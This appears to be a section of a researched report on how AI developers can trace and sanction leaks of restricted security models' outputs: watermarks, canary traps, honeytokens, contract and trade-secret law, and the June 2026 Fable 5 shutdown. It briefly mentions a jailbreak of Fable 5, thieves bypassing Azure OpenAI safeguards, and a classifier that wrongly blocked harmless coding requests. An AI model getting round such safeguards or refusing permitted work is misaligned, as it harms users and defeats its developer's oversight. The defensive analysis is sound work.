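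The statistics are strongest on whether the mark identifies the right customer, but only if the key is secret and the software works as intended. An accused customer can't easily check either condition. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect Claude's general watermark without the key. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks. A redesigned test found a clear pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. An unmarked model from another family also produced a similar-sized pattern. The developer could give the bank its key, but anyone with the key could forge the bank's mark. An independent examiner who holds the keys could check the accusation without that risk.

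A correct watermark can still point to an innocent customer. Suppose a security firm finds a leaked report on a hacked server and asks Claude to translate it. Claude chooses the words of the translation, so a per-customer watermark would identify the security firm. If the translation then appears online, the firm may look like the report's original source. A bank may also send its report to the maker of the flawed software, as it should, and someone there may leak it. An outsider may also use a borrowed or stolen login to request an exploit.

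A watermark can't show whether a user leaked a file deliberately, because a stolen file carries the same mark as one that an analyst sends to a friend. Suppose 100 marked reports leak, and the marks survive in 40 of them and always identify the right customer. In eight of the 40 cases, the source was someone outside the customer's team. In another eight, a thief took the file from a user's computer. Accusing the identified customer's users of deliberate leaking would then be right in only 24 of the 40 cases, or 60%.

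A separate key for each user would narrow the search within the bank and require only a little more text, provided the developer can tell the bank's employees apart. As with a match in the logs, the investigator would still need evidence from the bank's own computers, such as signs of malware or a record of the user sending the file out.

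## Canary traps and honeytokens

A watermark lies in the choice of words, so a thorough rewrite removes it. A developer can also vary the content, for example by including a detail in a bank's report that no other customer receives. That detail may survive even if someone translates the report or retells it over the phone.

In a canary trap, the developer gives each recipient a slightly different version of the same information, so a leaked version shows which recipient it came from. In a barium-meal test, an investigator checks an existing suspicion by giving a chosen item to one suspect and watching where it surfaces. A honeytoken is a decoy record, credential or file with no legitimate use, so any use of it signals a breach and can reveal an intruder whom nobody suspected.

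Writers don't use these names consistently. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) uses "barium meals" for giving every suspect a different version, which is called a canary trap here. In machine learning, a canary is often something researchers insert into private data to test whether a system reveals it. *ContextLeak* (2025), for instance, inserts random characters or false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west.

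### Spies and novelists

The barium-meal test is named after the chalky drink that shows up on an X-ray as it moves through a patient's gut. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, described the espionage version in his memoir *Spycatcher*. The British government campaigned from 1985 to 1991 to keep the book from the public, according to the CIA's *To Catch A Spy* (2025). Wright spent years looking for a Soviet agent at the top of MI5, but the investigations of both main suspects were inconclusive, so his memoir is better evidence that MI5 used the method than that it worked.

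Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. His hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret document and makes the prose lurid so that reporters will want to quote it word for word. A reporter could defeat this trap by paraphrasing, because only the wording differs between versions. Varying the facts avoids this weakness.

### Coleen Rooney's planted stories

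One well-documented barium-meal test took place on Instagram. Coleen Rooney, a British television personality, noticed that The Sun kept printing things she had shared only with approved followers. She suspected Rebekah Vardy, another footballer's wife. In April 2019, Rooney hid her Instagram stories from everyone except Vardy's account and hinted that she was looking into gender selection treatment. The Sun reported this four months later. On October 2, she posted a false story that the basement of her new house had flooded, and The Sun reported it six days later.

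Rooney publicly accused Vardy, who sued for libel. In *Vardy v Rooney*, the judge, Steyn (2022), found the accusation substantially true, so Vardy lost. The flood story was strong evidence because it was specific, false and visible to one account. Steyn saw no realistic possibility that it had come from anyone except Vardy or her agent, Caroline Watt.

Another planted story produced a false match. Rooney posted that she was making work decisions and that it might be time for Australia, a hint at the reality show *I'm a Celebrity*. Three days later, The Sun reported that she planned to revive her television career. She took this as another leak, but the article didn't mention the show. Its author later gave unchallenged evidence that Vardy was not his source, and Rooney conceded the point. Newspapers often speculate about celebrities returning to television, so a vague hint was a poor test.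 Similarly, an AI developer that planted the remark "check the parser" would learn little if attackers later exploited a parser.

Keeping the test secret and confined to one suspect was also hard. In August, Watt told Vardy that she thought Rooney was posting to see whether someone was talking to the press, yet the flood story still reached The Sun in October. Steyn found that three other followers had each seen one post during the second stage of the test. None of them saw the flood story, which would have been much weaker evidence if they had.

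### Genius's apostrophes

Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, used a hidden pattern to show that someone was copying its transcriptions. The Second Circuit's *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022) and the lower court's ruling attached to it describe the company's allegation that, from 2016, it mixed curly and straight apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "REDHANDED" in Morse code. Genius alleged that it then found the pattern in lyrics that Google displayed above its search results. Google said the examples Genius had sent came from LyricFind, a Canadian company that supplied it with lyrics.

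The word takes 22 dots and dashes. If each apostrophe were equally likely to be curly or straight, the pattern would arise by chance in about one in four million songs with that many apostrophes. Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying* objected that the facts did not show Google had copied anything, because many sites license the same lyrics. A shared license would explain identical words but not identical apostrophes. The objection is stronger when applied to who did the copying, because the pattern shows only where a transcription originated.

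After the Wall Street Journal reported the allegations in June 2019, the pattern disappeared from Google's results. Genius then created a second, secret pattern that spelled "GENIUS" and marked one group of songs with the old pattern, another with the new one, and a third with both. Only the new pattern appeared on Google, even in songs that carried both. Software that standardized apostrophes would have erased both patterns, so if the allegation is right, someone probably removed the published one deliberately.

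Genius still lost its lawsuit. Music publishers usually own the copyright in lyrics, so Genius sued for breach of its website's terms and for unfair competition. The courts ruled that federal copyright law displaced these claims and dismissed the case without deciding whether anyone had copied anything. Genius also couldn't have used the pattern to identify which visitor copied the lyrics, because every visitor saw the same apostrophes. The pattern worked like a trap street, a false street that mapmakers add to catch copiers.

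### Fifty recipients and six variations

A canary trap is most useful when many people receive the same document. If an AI developer's model finds a flaw in a widely used library, the developer might warn 50 organizations before the patch comes out. Giving each MAPP partner a different version might have helped Microsoft trace its 2012 leak.

The developer could vary the warning in six ways, with two options for each. For example, it could discuss either the Windows or the Linux version first, and include either of two equally effective sample files. This gives 2⁶ = 64 distinct versions, enough for each of the 50 recipients to get a different one. If a complete copy leaks, the developer can identify its recipient by looking up its combination of options.

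If only three variations appear in the leak, eight of the 64 versions match it, and about six of those will belong to recipients. If only one appears, about half the recipients remain under suspicion. More variations help, as the table shows for 50 recipients whose versions the developer assigns at random.

| Variations in the document | Variations visible in the leak | Innocent recipients who also match, on average |
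|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.05 |

Two recipients who compare their copies and leak a mixture would probably frame someone else. If copies vary in six places, theirs will typically differ in three, so they can produce eight versions, including their own two. Each of the other six has about a 77% chance of belonging to one of the 48 innocent recipients.

With 20 variations, the leaked version is very unlikely to match an innocent recipient's copy exactly, but the pair are still difficult to trace. Their copies differ in about ten places. If the pair choose between the options at random, the leaked version matches each of their copies on about 15 of the 20 variations. On average, one of the 48 innocent recipients would match at least that well by chance. Codes designed against collusion solve this problem, but they need far more variations than a short warning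 has room for.

The developer also needs a record of who received which version. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a feed that answers each request with a new document containing errors. Every error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared in only one document. Searching the web for those errors could not reveal who else had used the feed, because other users had received different errors. A developer that kept no list of its planted details would have the same problem.

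### How convincing decoys are

Honeytokens don't require a list of recipients, but they have to look real. Lance Spitzner, a security researcher who helped popularize them in 2003, gave the example of a fake hospital record for a patient named John F. Kennedy, which no employee had a reason to open. Brian Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University later built decoy documents that alert their owner when someone opens them. They argued that a good decoy should tempt an intruder without interfering with legitimate work.

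Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to passwords. Their system stores several false passwords, called honeywords, alongside each real one, and a separate server records which is real. A thief who steals the list and logs in with a honeyword sets off an alarm.

Language models can write such decoys. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested 210 prompts for producing them and measured how often an attacker's software could pick out the real password. The software succeeded 15.15% of the time against honeywords from a language model, compared with a reported 29.29% for Juels and Rivest's method. The model's decoys were therefore harder to tell from the real password, but still distinguishable if each list held 20 passwords, a common choice in such tests, since blind guessing would then succeed only 5% of the time. The study used models from 2024 or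 earlier, and current ones may do better.

These figures measure how real a decoy looks, not how often intruders use it. Appearance hardly matters for decoys such as API keys. People choose passwords in recognizable ways, but an API key is a random string, so a decoy key can look exactly like a real one, and only its location could make an intruder suspicious.

### Decoys around a restricted model

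Honeytokens might have exposed the group that reportedly guessed where Anthropic hosted Mythos Preview. Anthropic could place decoy models at similar addresses in its vendors' systems, where no contractor has a reason to connect, and leave decoy API keys in the vendors' files. Connecting to a decoy model or using a decoy key would trigger an alert, even if the intruder asked only harmless questions. The decoy models would not catch someone who guessed the right address on the first try.

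Alerts from decoys can be much more reliable than those from general usage monitoring. In the earlier example of ten leakers among 10,000 users, only about 7% of monitoring alerts identified a leaker. If one honest user in 10,000 touches a decoy and three of the ten leakers do, three out of four decoy alerts identify a leaker. However, authorized security tests can also trigger decoys, because trying out credentials is part of a red team's job. Decoys also miss leaks that don't involve touching one, such as when an analyst sends her own exploit to a friend.

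The victim of an attack can also use canaries to find the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes that an investigator place a unique reference code in text that the attacking AI agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's developer searches its logs from that period for the code. A match could expose the account through which an outsider uses a restricted model.

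If the attacker's software rewrites text before the model sees it, the code disappears. Chocron and colleagues also use meaning as a mark, such as a particular combination of a web page's subject, layout and style. An agent needs this information to do its task, so removing it makes the agent less useful to the attacker. They report near-perfect detection with simple codes when nobody tries to evade them, and say that the meaning-based marks remain detectable under attack. Both methods need searchable logs, so neither would work under ZDR if nobody kept the text.

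Planted claims might also reveal distillation. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) plants unusual associations in training documents, such as praise for one method as the gold standard in network security, and tests whether a model has learned them. Even when all the documents were paraphrased, the test scored 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a model trained on the planted claims would look more suspicious than one that wasn't in roughly 86% of comparisons. The test is useful for choosing which models to investigate, but too weak to justify accusing anyone. A developer that planted such claims in a restricted model's answers would also give honest customers misleading security advice.

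### Planting false findings

The developer could create a distinctive canary by telling one bank about an invented vulnerability, then waiting for someone to discuss it on a criminal forum. The evidence would survive even if a recipient described the vulnerability in their own words.

Planting false findings would waste honest customers' time. If each of 500 organizations received one false finding a month and spent four hours checking it, together they would lose 2,000 hours a month, about the working time of 12 people. Some might change working code to fix a nonexistent flaw. Security teams already have to sort real flaws from a model's mistakes, and a team that knew its supplier also planted errors might start to dismiss true findings.

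False findings can also make honest behavior look like a leak. If the bank reported an invented flaw to the software's maker, as it should, the canary would appear outside the bank, and the maker would waste time on it too.

A developer can avoid these drawbacks by varying only the wording or order, but a paraphrase may then remove the mark. The order of topics survives a sentence-by-sentence rewrite but not a short summary. A better compromise is to vary which true but optional details each customer gets, such as the choice of sample file. These details can survive a paraphrase without misleading anyone, though a leaker can still leave them out. A short answer may also have too few optional details to identify one customer among thousands.

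False findings are easier to justify in a barium-meal test of one suspect. If the bank already suspects an analyst, it could agree to let the developer show her an invented flaw in a test system that nobody else uses. The bank would know not to act on the finding, and if she were innocent, she would lose only a few hours. Routinely giving false findings to every customer would waste the time of thousands of honest people to catch a few leakers, which is hard to defend when true details can partly serve the same purpose.

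### From a leaked copy to a person

Like a watermark, a surfaced canary identifies a copy or an account, but not the person who leaked it. Vardy's agent, Watt, also had access to her account, and Steyn thought Watt had probably passed the stories to The Sun. Steyn held Vardy responsible because their messages showed that she knew of the leaks and took part in them. Some messages were missing, and in *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), the High Court found that the loss was deliberate and inferred that the missing data would have helped Rooney. Similarly, a bank that deleted its logs after learning of an investigation might strengthen the case against it.

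A canary can also be used to frame someone. A colleague could leak the analyst's version, and an employee of the developer who knows the assignments could implicate any customer. As with a tamper-evident log, the developer could give an outside party a hash of the full list of which version went to which customer in advance. This would expose any later change to the list, but would not stop an employee from leaking the bank's real copy.

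Careful wording may not protect a developer that accuses the wrong customer. Rooney's post named "Rebekah Vardy's account", but an earlier ruling held that readers would take this to mean Vardy herself. Rooney won because she proved the accusation true. Her public interest defense failed because she had not given Vardy a chance to respond. A developer that traces a leaked version to a bank should therefore show the bank the evidence and hear its explanation before naming it publicly.

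## Whether confidentiality agreements and penalties can be enforced

A developer that traces a leaked exploit to a bank can end the bank's access on its own. To collect money, it has to convince an arbitrator or a judge that the bank breached the contract and that the breach caused the developer a loss. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI publish make both hard to prove, partly because the customer owns the model's output.

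### What a vetted customer signs

A company that joins CVP has usually already accepted Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under those terms, it must follow Anthropic's usage policy and "is responsible for all activity under its account". It may not use the service to train a competing model or resell access without approval. CVP also requires it to limit its use to its own security work and attest to the security controls for its tier. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as "grounds for removal from the program". A testing firm that wants to work for clients must accept a further contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In October 2026, Anthropic also required such firms to confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off.

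OpenAI's customers accept similar limits. The standard services agreement in force from May 2025 until a new version replaced it in January 2026 barred customers from sharing one login among several people, leasing out accounts or trading API keys. Daybreak users must also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which applies even to well-meant work done "in excess of granted authorization", such as testing a second server when the owner has agreed to only one.

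Anthropic summarizes CVP's rules on its help page and lets applicants download the terms they accepted, but it does not appear to have published those terms or the partner addendum. The agreements with Project Glasswing's members are not public either. Any of these documents could contain stricter secrecy clauses than the standard terms.

### Taking a leaked exploit through the steps of a claim

Suppose an analyst at the bank sends an exploit to a friend, who sells it. Criminals use it to shut down a hospital, which loses $20 million. To recover damages from the bank, the developer must prove that the bank owed it a duty, that someone breached that duty, that the bank is responsible for the breach, and that the developer suffered a loss.

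Standard terms may not require a customer to keep a model's outputs secret. In the confidentiality clause of Anthropic's standard terms, each side promises to protect only the other's information. The model's outputs count as the customer's confidential information, so the clause requires Anthropic to keep the bank's exploit secret but does not require the bank to do so. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has the same structure. A copy of OpenAI's terms captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, an online archive of such documents, still gives customers ownership of the output.

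The developer would have to rely on the rules about use instead. OpenAI's agreement is better suited because it prohibits illegal use of both the service and the customer's content, which includes outputs. Anthropic's restrictions cover use of the service, and the bank could argue that emailing a file is not use of the service. CVP's limit to internal work might prohibit the email, though the bank could reply that the analyst requested the exploit for an authorized internal test. A program term that allowed exploit code to be shared only with named people, except to report flaws, would settle the question.

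Even with a clear duty, a leak does not prove a breach, because the source may be a thief or a software maker that the bank rightly warned. If the file was stolen, the developer has a claim only if the bank failed to protect it as promised. If the bank's security attestations listed controls on outbound network traffic and it had none, the developer can prove a breach from the bank's network settings, without tracing the file. The developer would still have to show that this breach caused its loss.

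In a civil case, the developer normally has to show that its account of events is more likely true than not. A log entry or a watermark may connect the file to the bank's account, and under the rule about account activity, the developer does not have to prove which employee made the request. But the analyst sent the file outside the account, and the bank could argue that she was acting for herself. If she leaked only a hint, the claim would probably fail, because independent discovery was about six times as likely as a leak in the earlier illustration, which put the chance of a leak at about 15%.

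### Whose loss it is

Contract damages normally compensate the person who received the promise. The $20 million loss is the hospital's, and it has no contract with the bank. It can't sue under the developer's contract either. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly gives outsiders no right to do so.

The developer might spend $150,000 on the investigation and lose $2 million in business from customers who leave. Suppose the bank paid $300,000 in fees over the past year. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and goodwill, and cap most other damages at the past 12 months' fees, so Anthropic could recover at most $150,000, or nothing if the arbitrator considered the investigation an indirect loss. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that broke the use restrictions could owe for lost business, but a cap would still limit the total to $300,000. That cap did not apply to gross negligence or willful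 misconduct, so the two sides would probably argue over whether the analyst's intent counted as the bank's.

If the hospital sues the developer, the hospital's loss can become the developer's. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for what its AI agents do. That case involves no leak by a vetted customer, and the claim may fail. But if the hospital brought a similar suit over the exploit and won, the developer could try to recover the money from the bank.

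Both companies' terms require this through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal liability. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against outside claims related to their prohibited use of the service and pay any resulting judgment, with no cap. The bank could therefore owe the full $20 million, although its direct liability to Anthropic would be at most $300,000. The bank would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement. It might again dispute that the leak involved use of the service.

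### A $10 million clause

A contract can avoid the need to prove loss by fixing a payment in advance. For example, a developer could add a clause requiring a customer to pay $10 million for each leak. Neither company's standard terms set such a sum for leaks, though the unpublished contracts might.

American courts enforce a fixed sum for breach of contract if it reasonably forecasts the loss, but not if it punishes the breach. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, judges the sum against the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. Both companies' standard terms apply California law to American customers. In contracts between businesses, California law presumes that a clause fixing damages is valid, so the bank would have to show that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed.

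The bank would have a good case. Suppose the developer expected a typical leak to cost it $200,000 to investigate, and one leak in 50 to cost it another $20 million in lost business. The average loss would be $600,000, and the $10 million penalty is about 17 times that. The developer could answer that lost trust is hard to measure and that the worst leaks would cost far more than the average. But the clause also charges the same amount for a shared login as for a working exploit, which makes it look like a punishment. A scale from $50,000 for a shared login to $2 million for an exploit would be easier to defend, especially if the developer had kept a record of how it calculated the amounts.

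English courts are more willing to enforce a fixed sum that a developer sets for breach. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided in the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed by almost an hour in a free car park. The overstay had cost the operator nothing, but the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other drivers.

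A developer likewise has an interest, beyond its own lost revenue, in keeping exploits away from criminals. The Supreme Court also presumed that parties with good advice and similar bargaining power can judge for themselves what is fair. A court might therefore enforce a $10 million charge against a large bank that leaked an exploit, but it probably wouldn't do so against an independent bug hunter, or for a careless screenshot that harmed nobody.

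A developer would have to choose the English rule deliberately, because the standard terms of both companies apply Irish law to customers in the United Kingdom. Irish courts have kept an older test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. The developer would also have to exempt the payment from the liability cap in its own terms. Otherwise a customer that paid $300,000 a year could argue that it owes no more than that.

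### Court orders against further leaks

Sometimes a developer would rather stop a leak than collect damages. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys can face fines or jail. Both companies' terms let them ask a court for an injunction without going through arbitration first. Injunctions suit access leaks because a court can order a reseller who is still selling access to stop.

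An injunction is less useful once an exploit has leaked from the bank. A court can order the analyst to delete her copy, but the order does not bind strangers who downloaded the file. Courts are also reluctant to forbid people from repeating information that is already public. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to permanently bar newspapers from reporting the contents of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, largely because the book was already on sale abroad.

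### Trade secret law

Trade secret law does not require a contract with the leaker, so it can apply to the friend as well as the analyst. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Exploits can qualify as trade secrets, as they did in the case of Peter Williams.

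Williams's employer owned what he stole, but an AI developer has given up ownership of its model's outputs, which would make the bank the natural party to sue the analyst. Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs subject to the customer's compliance with its terms, so it could argue that a customer in breach never received those rights. But Anthropic also disclaims any rights in customer content, which weakens that argument.

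The bank would then have to show that it took reasonable measures. The controls it attested to for CVP would support that claim, though letting testers post exploits in a company-wide chat would weaken it. The bank may also have trouble showing that the exploit was secret, since OpenAI warns customers that other users may receive similar output. Someone who got the same exploit from their own account has not stolen it from the bank.

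### Computer crime after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper reason. The court found that a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database.

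The analyst is in much the same position as the sergeant. She is allowed to use the restricted model, so asking it for an exploit to give to her friend probably doesn't violate the act. An employee who breaks into the red team's workspace without being assigned to it probably does violate the act. Assigning access by role therefore gives prosecutors a basis for charges that a rule in a contract may not. The court left open whether contracts and policies can put part of a computer off limits.

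A friend who borrows the analyst's login is a harder case. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the company did not break the law just by violating Facebook's terms, but did break it by continuing after Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop. A developer that finds an outsider using an account should therefore block the login and also send the outsider a clear written demand to stop, since the outsider may come back through another login.

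Other criminal laws still apply, so prosecutors could charge the analyst with helping her friend if she knew he planned to attack the hospital. The gap after *Van Buren* mostly protects people who pass things on without knowing what the recipient will do, or who leave no proof that they knew.

### What a contract cannot keep secret

Some disclosures are lawful whatever the analyst or the bank has signed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. If the bank is hiding a break-in, the analyst could send the exploit to a regulator as evidence, but this protection would not cover her if she posted it online. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible violations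 of securities law to the agency.

Other laws require disclosure. Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. If attackers use the leaked exploit against a commercial payment product, the product's maker will have to report the flaw even if it promised the bank to keep the flaw secret. But most flaws that a model finds are not yet under attack, so this duty doesn't prevent contracts from restricting what customers do with them.

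Both companies' confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, whichever government makes the demand. A company under China's flaw-reporting law could cite a clause like this to justify handing over what it had learned. Better wording would not help much, since a company that must choose between a foreign contract and its own government will usually obey the government. The developer therefore has to consider this risk before it approves the company.

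It is less clear whether a developer can forbid customers to discuss flaws in their own code. Anthropic initially did something close to this with Glasswing's members. According to Quartz (2026), they had to keep their findings inside the program until May 2026, when Anthropic began letting them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Members must still follow responsible disclosure, which means allowing time for a patch and leaving out details that would help an attacker. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Reuters, 2026) described the change as a revision of Anthropic's earlier position.

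Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Critics feared that secrecy would leave smaller organizations exposed, and large banks were already passing findings to community banks outside the program. But according to Quartz, Anthropic said that members had themselves asked for secrecy because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets.

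Companies can generally agree to keep quiet about their own affairs, so a court might enforce a ban on disclosing flaws in a member's own code for the weeks it takes to write a patch. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend, because it would stop a bank from warning others about a danger in code it owns. A looser rule that allows responsible disclosure makes breaches harder to prove. A member that publishes exploit code a week after the patch can say it followed the rule, and the developer would have to show that a week was too short.

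### Collecting from the person responsible

The person who leaks has often signed nothing with the developer. The analyst's employer, the bank, accepted the terms, so the developer can sue the bank, which can then discipline or sue her under her employment contract. A developer could instead have each tester sign a personal promise, which would be practical for a team of at most 75. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, which covers its suppliers, similarly requires subcontractors to have their assigned staff sign confidentiality agreements or to bind them in writing some other way.

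A signed confidentiality agreement doesn't help much if the leaker has no money to pay damages. Everything Williams earned from his thefts would have covered less than 4% of his employer's loss. An independent researcher with Defense Access may have few assets, and a reseller's shell company may have none.

Agreements are harder to enforce against foreign customers, although the arbitration clauses help. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. No comparable treaty obliges most countries to enforce a judgment or injunction from a California court. The developer also has to find assets in the country where it wants to collect, and the arbitrator has no power over the friend, who never agreed to arbitration.

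Under Anthropic's terms, neither side can begin arbitration until 45 days after a formal notice of the dispute. Anthropic normally deletes prompts and answers after 30 days, so it has to preserve the relevant records as soon as it suspects a leak.

Even a developer with good evidence may prefer not to sue. Suing would lose it a paying customer and draw attention to its own leak. The bank could demand to see how the developer's monitoring and watermarks work, and future leakers could learn from anything that became public. Other customers might also hesitate to share sensitive code with a company that sues its clients.

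There appears to be no public record of a developer suing a vetted customer, or collecting a penalty from one, for leaking a restricted model or its outputs. Arbitration is usually private, so such a case could have ended without becoming public. In the closest public lawsuit, filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and reselling access. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that the group used, and Microsoft later named defendants in several countries.

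Microsoft had no contract to enforce against those thieves. It had one with Hangzhou DPTech, but announced no claim for damages when it expelled the firm from MAPP in 2012.

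## Revoking access, and whether sanctions deter

A developer that suspects a leak can switch off a customer's access without going to court. It doesn't have to estimate what the leak cost, and it can act on evidence too weak to win a lawsuit. For a customer that depends on the model, losing access may also hurt more than any damages the developer could collect.

The low standard of proof is also the main danger. Suppose that leaving a leaker in place would cause $5 million of harm on average, while wrongly cutting off an innocent bank would cost the bank $500,000. If the developer weighed only these two costs, it would revoke access whenever the chance of guilt was above one in 11. But among banks cut off near that threshold, about ten of every 11 would be innocent. A short suspension during an investigation costs an innocent bank much less than permanent removal.

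Under the CVP terms, Anthropic can re-examine, reduce or end a customer's access in its "sole discretion" whenever it sees a breach of its policies. Anthropic alone decides whether a breach has occurred. The program's page gives no notice period and describes no appeal. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the page doesn't extend this to customers that Anthropic has removed. An appeal would help customers who lose access by mistake, as some Daybreak Blue users did in August because of a technical issue.

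Narrowing a customer's access is a milder sanction than revoking it. If a bank's testers shared a login, Anthropic could move the bank from Red Team Access to Defense Access. The bank could still analyze malware and validate flaws while it fixed the login problem.

### Credential, user, organization or model

A developer can revoke access at four levels. The table uses the example of an analyst who leaks.

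| What the developer withdraws | Who loses access | What the analyst can still use |
|---|---|---|
| A credential, such as an API key or login session | Whoever uses that credential | Her account, through a new login or key |
| A user | One person | A colleague's login or the company's shared gateway |
| An organization | Everyone in it | Public models, or an account at another approved company |
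| A model | Every customer | Other models with similar abilities |

At every level, she keeps the outputs she has already received and whatever she learned from them. If she sent a friend 40 exploits before the developer removed her, the removal only stops her from generating more. The friend can still use those 40 until someone patches the flaws, so the bank should also review her past requests and warn the makers of the affected software. Revocation works better against an access leak, because a friend who only borrowed her login can't request anything new once it is revoked.

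The developer can revoke one person's access only if it can tell that person apart from other users. If twelve testers share one service account, the developer has to cut off all twelve or ask the bank to identify the right one. Removing a user may also leave her software running, because Anthropic's older workspace keys keep working after their creator leaves.

A company that loses CVP access in one Claude organization could reapply from another, because each organization applies separately. Anthropic would notice only if it compared details such as registration numbers.

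### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government forced it to withdraw both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive required the company to stop all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

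The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor later reported that suspected Chinese access was also part of the reason.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Outlook Business. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the American users the order did not cover. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model for national security reasons. It advised customers to look for software that called the models automatically, since a foreign employee could reach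 them through an internal tool without logging in to Anthropic.

Some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this to Bloomberg, but it was unclear how Anthropic decided which Glasswing members could continue. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned that it would not get the access it had been promised. It apparently never had access, although heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported that it had lost it. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that Anthropic had invited the agency after a meeting on May 29, and that an ENISA official said it did not yet have active access.

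The government restored access in stages. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a June 26 letter that did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so honest users were still affected after the shutdown ended. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters.

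Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

### What the shutdown cost and achieved

American users lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, said the halt would cut short defenders' early period of experimentation. Even if Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, it would have been badly targeted. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the order shut out French or British defenders of critical infrastructure but did not cover American criminals.

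The security benefit is uncertain. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company stood to benefit from this result, and the test covered only what was in Amazon's report, not everything Mythos 5 can do. If the result is right, though, withdrawing the models did very little to keep attackers from getting what Amazon had found.

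Better records could make a future order less disruptive. Employers usually know their employees' nationalities, so they could assign people to separate workspaces in advance, and the developer could then switch off only the affected workspaces. Some companies already impose similar limits. According to heise online, JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. However, sorting users by nationality would require more personal data and would still treat allied defenders as a threat.

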